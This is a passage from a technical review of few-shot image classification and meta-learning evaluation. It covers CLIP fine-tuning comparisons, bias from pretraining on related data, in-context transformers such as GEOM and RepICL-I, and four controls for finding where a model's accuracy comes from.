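They then kept one network, CLIP's image encoder, and changed the adaptation method. A linear classifier on frozen features averaged 77.2%, plain fine-tuning 81.0%, and seven more elaborate methods between 81.2% and 82.3%. Average accuracy varied by 16 points across networks, or 8 without the old ResNet-50, and by 1.3 points across fine-tuning methods. Networks with different pretraining data also differ in architecture and training method, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of more pretraining images.

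Full fine-tuning had the lowest average of the eight fine-tuning methods that Luo and colleagues tested on image networks, although they write that it consistently outperforms methods that train fewer parameters. It came first when they adapted CLIP's image and text networks together, with 82.7% against 81.5% for the best of the specialised methods.

CLIP can also directly test whether these tasks need a support set, because it can classify a picture without labelled examples by comparing it with the names of the classes. This gave an average of 69.1% on FewTrans, compared with 82.7% after fine-tuning. The labelled pictures raised accuracy only from 92.9% to 94.9% on the everyday objects in CIFAR-100, but from 46.0% to 77.2% on plant diseases. The plant disease score is therefore good evidence of learning from examples, unlike the higher score on CIFAR-100.

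### Pretraining on abundant related data

Galan-Cuenca and colleagues object that the standard benchmarks let a model train on thousands of pictures from a dataset's other classes. This gives the model plenty of data from the target domain, even if none of it comes from the target classes. Someone with five scans of a rare disease may have no such collection to train on.

One study compared three starting points on eight datasets of natural images, handwriting, historical symbols, music notation and medical scans. One model learned from the support set alone. A second trained first on other classes from the same dataset, which is ordinary meta-training, although the study calls it pretraining, and a third trained first on a different dataset. Compared with learning from the support set alone, training first on the same dataset raised accuracy by 33.41 points on average, and training first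 on a different one raised it by 23.75. The study calls the 9.66-point difference an "optimistic bias".

The average gain conceals large differences between datasets. For the handwriting, symbol and music datasets, training on the same dataset added 37 to 46 points. For miniImageNet it added 9.97 points, only 2.02 more than training on other data, and for CIFAR-FS the difference was 2.98 points. The objection is therefore much weaker for the photograph benchmarks that researchers usually use to compare methods. In one 20-way 5-shot Omniglot test, training on the best outside source gave 72.6% accuracy, while training on Omniglot's own training classes gave only 61.7%.

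These models also performed poorly by published standards. Those trained on Omniglot reached 62.3% on its 5-way 1-shot tasks, where matching networks had reached 98.1% ten years earlier. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues trained for 4,000 episodes on 40-by-40-pixel images, while Chen, Wang and colleagues had used 60,000 episodes for 1-shot tasks. Longer training could change the size of the gap considerably.

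The term "bias" is accurate only for users who lack related data. A museum with a large labelled collection of beetles can expect roughly the in-domain score when it adds new species. The training data also doesn't need labels. One variant treated each unlabelled picture as its own class and used altered copies of it as support examples. When the model was then fine-tuned on each test task, this training added 27.71 points, compared with 27.97 for training with real labels from other datasets.

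### Transformers that learn without weight updates

A transformer that reads the support set as input has no inner gradient steps to freeze, so evidence that it learns from that set has to come from its scores. In *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization*, Braccaioli, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2025) trained one such transformer, GEOM, on Meta-Album, a collection of 30 image datasets in ten domains. They left out one domain at a time, tested on it, and found that accuracy improved as they added training datasets from the other domains.

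Braccaioli and colleagues also trained a version on ImageNet and checked how many ImageNet classes appeared in each test dataset. This version did better than GEOM on large animals and human actions, where many classes overlapped, and they attribute this to memorisation. But it did worse than GEOM on satellite pictures, which share many class names with ImageNet but look quite different from ordinary photographs.

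Tests on outside datasets need the same check. GEOM scored 78.40% on EuroSAT and the ImageNet version 56.70%, but GEOM's training for this test had included satellite pictures. Both versions also encode pictures with a frozen ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, so the leave-one-out tests exclude a domain from the transformer's training but not from the whole system's. Replacing ResNet-50 with CLIP changed the comparison little, but the problem remains because CLIP was pretrained on far more pictures.

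Comparing a transformer with a simple classifier on the same frozen features separates the transformer's contribution from the encoder's. Liu and colleagues used logistic regression as this control in RepShiftBench, and their transformer, RepICL-I, beat it only narrowly.

In the paper's analysis, RepICL-I's small gain over logistic regression came from queries where the support set was misleading. In 36.3% of queries, the average of a wrong class in the support set was at least as close to the query as the average of the right class. Logistic regression got 24.66% of these right and RepICL-I 27.55%. On the remaining, easier queries, logistic regression was slightly better, at 92.78% against 92.33%. So meta-training taught RepICL-I something about handling misleading support sets.

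Training on varied datasets seems to be part of the reason RepICL-I beats logistic regression. With only one training dataset per modality, it lost 0.1 to 0.5 points, which is between a quarter and three fifths of its average lead. The rescaling that RepICL applies to each episode is not enough by itself to produce this lead. It lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 0.2 to 0.3 points and that of TabPFN, an existing in-context learner, by more than 6. These results are modest but fairly direct evidence that RepICL learned how to learn from a support set, although most of its accuracy comes from the encoders.

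### Does the source of the accuracy matter?

Someone who wants to sort photographs of mushrooms has no reason to care whether the accuracy comes from pretraining, meta-training or the support set. Average query accuracy does not separate these sources either, because it measures the performance of the whole procedure $A$, however $A$ was produced. If plain fine-tuning of a good network does as well as an elaborate meta-learner, the user can fine-tune and save some effort.

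The source of a model's accuracy doesn't matter for tasks like those in the test, but it does matter for predicting accuracy on other tasks. After fine-tuning, CLIP scored 95.4% on human actions but only 54.8% on fungi, where DINOv2-base reached 74.9%. Luo and colleagues attribute CLIP's weakness to the fungi's Latin names, which are rare in its training text. Fine-tuning CLIP's image network without the names raised its accuracy on fungi to 58.9%. A user who knew that CLIP's accuracy on everyday objects came largely from the objects' names could have expected lower accuracy on fungi.

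The source of a high score also matters to researchers deciding what to improve. On FewTrans, a better pretrained network would usually raise accuracy more than a better adaptation method.

### Controls that separate the explanations

Four controls help to establish where a score comes from.

| Control | If meta-training taught the model to learn | If the accuracy comes from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
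| Score the model before adaptation | Far below the final score | Close to the final score |
| Shuffle the support labels | Predictions follow the new labels | Predictions stay the same |
| Fit a simple classifier to fixed features | Clearly below the meta-learner | About equal to the meta-learner |
| Check overlap with pretraining data | Similar accuracy with and without overlap | Much higher accuracy with overlap |

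Suppose a 5-way learner is 70% accurate, and a tester renumbers the support pictures so that each class gets another class's number. If the learner relies on the labels, it will still be 70% accurate by the new numbering but only 7.5% accurate by the old one, assuming its mistakes are spread evenly over the other four classes. If it ignores the labels, it will still be 70% accurate by the old numbering.

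The first two controls are informative for regression, for classes with permanent numbers and for models that can read class names. When class numbers are random, the result of these controls is known in advance for any learner that scores above chance. Yin and colleagues used accuracy before adaptation as a control and found that, with permanent numbers, unregularised MAML was already accurate on training tasks before adapting, but inaccurate on new tasks after adapting.

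The fixed-feature control needs two comparisons. The first puts a simple classifier on the meta-learner's own features to test its adaptation rule. For MAML on 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet, the simple classifier scored 48.4% and normal adaptation scored 46.9%, so the gradient steps gave no advantage over the simple classifier. The second comparison puts the same classifier on features from ordinary training on the same data to test whether meta-training improved the features. Both comparisons should use the same episodes, and the ordinary network should get as much tuning as the meta-learner.

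None of these three controls can show whether the test classes were new to the pretrained network. To find out, a tester has to search the pretraining data for the test classes and, ideally, the test pictures. This is feasible for ImageNet but much harder for a collection of 400 million pictures from the web. If the network is more accurate on classes that appear in the pretraining data, that doesn't prove the overlap raised its score, because those classes may simply be easier. The tester should also run a network that saw neither group of classes in pretraining, and check whether the difference in accuracy is larger for the network under test.
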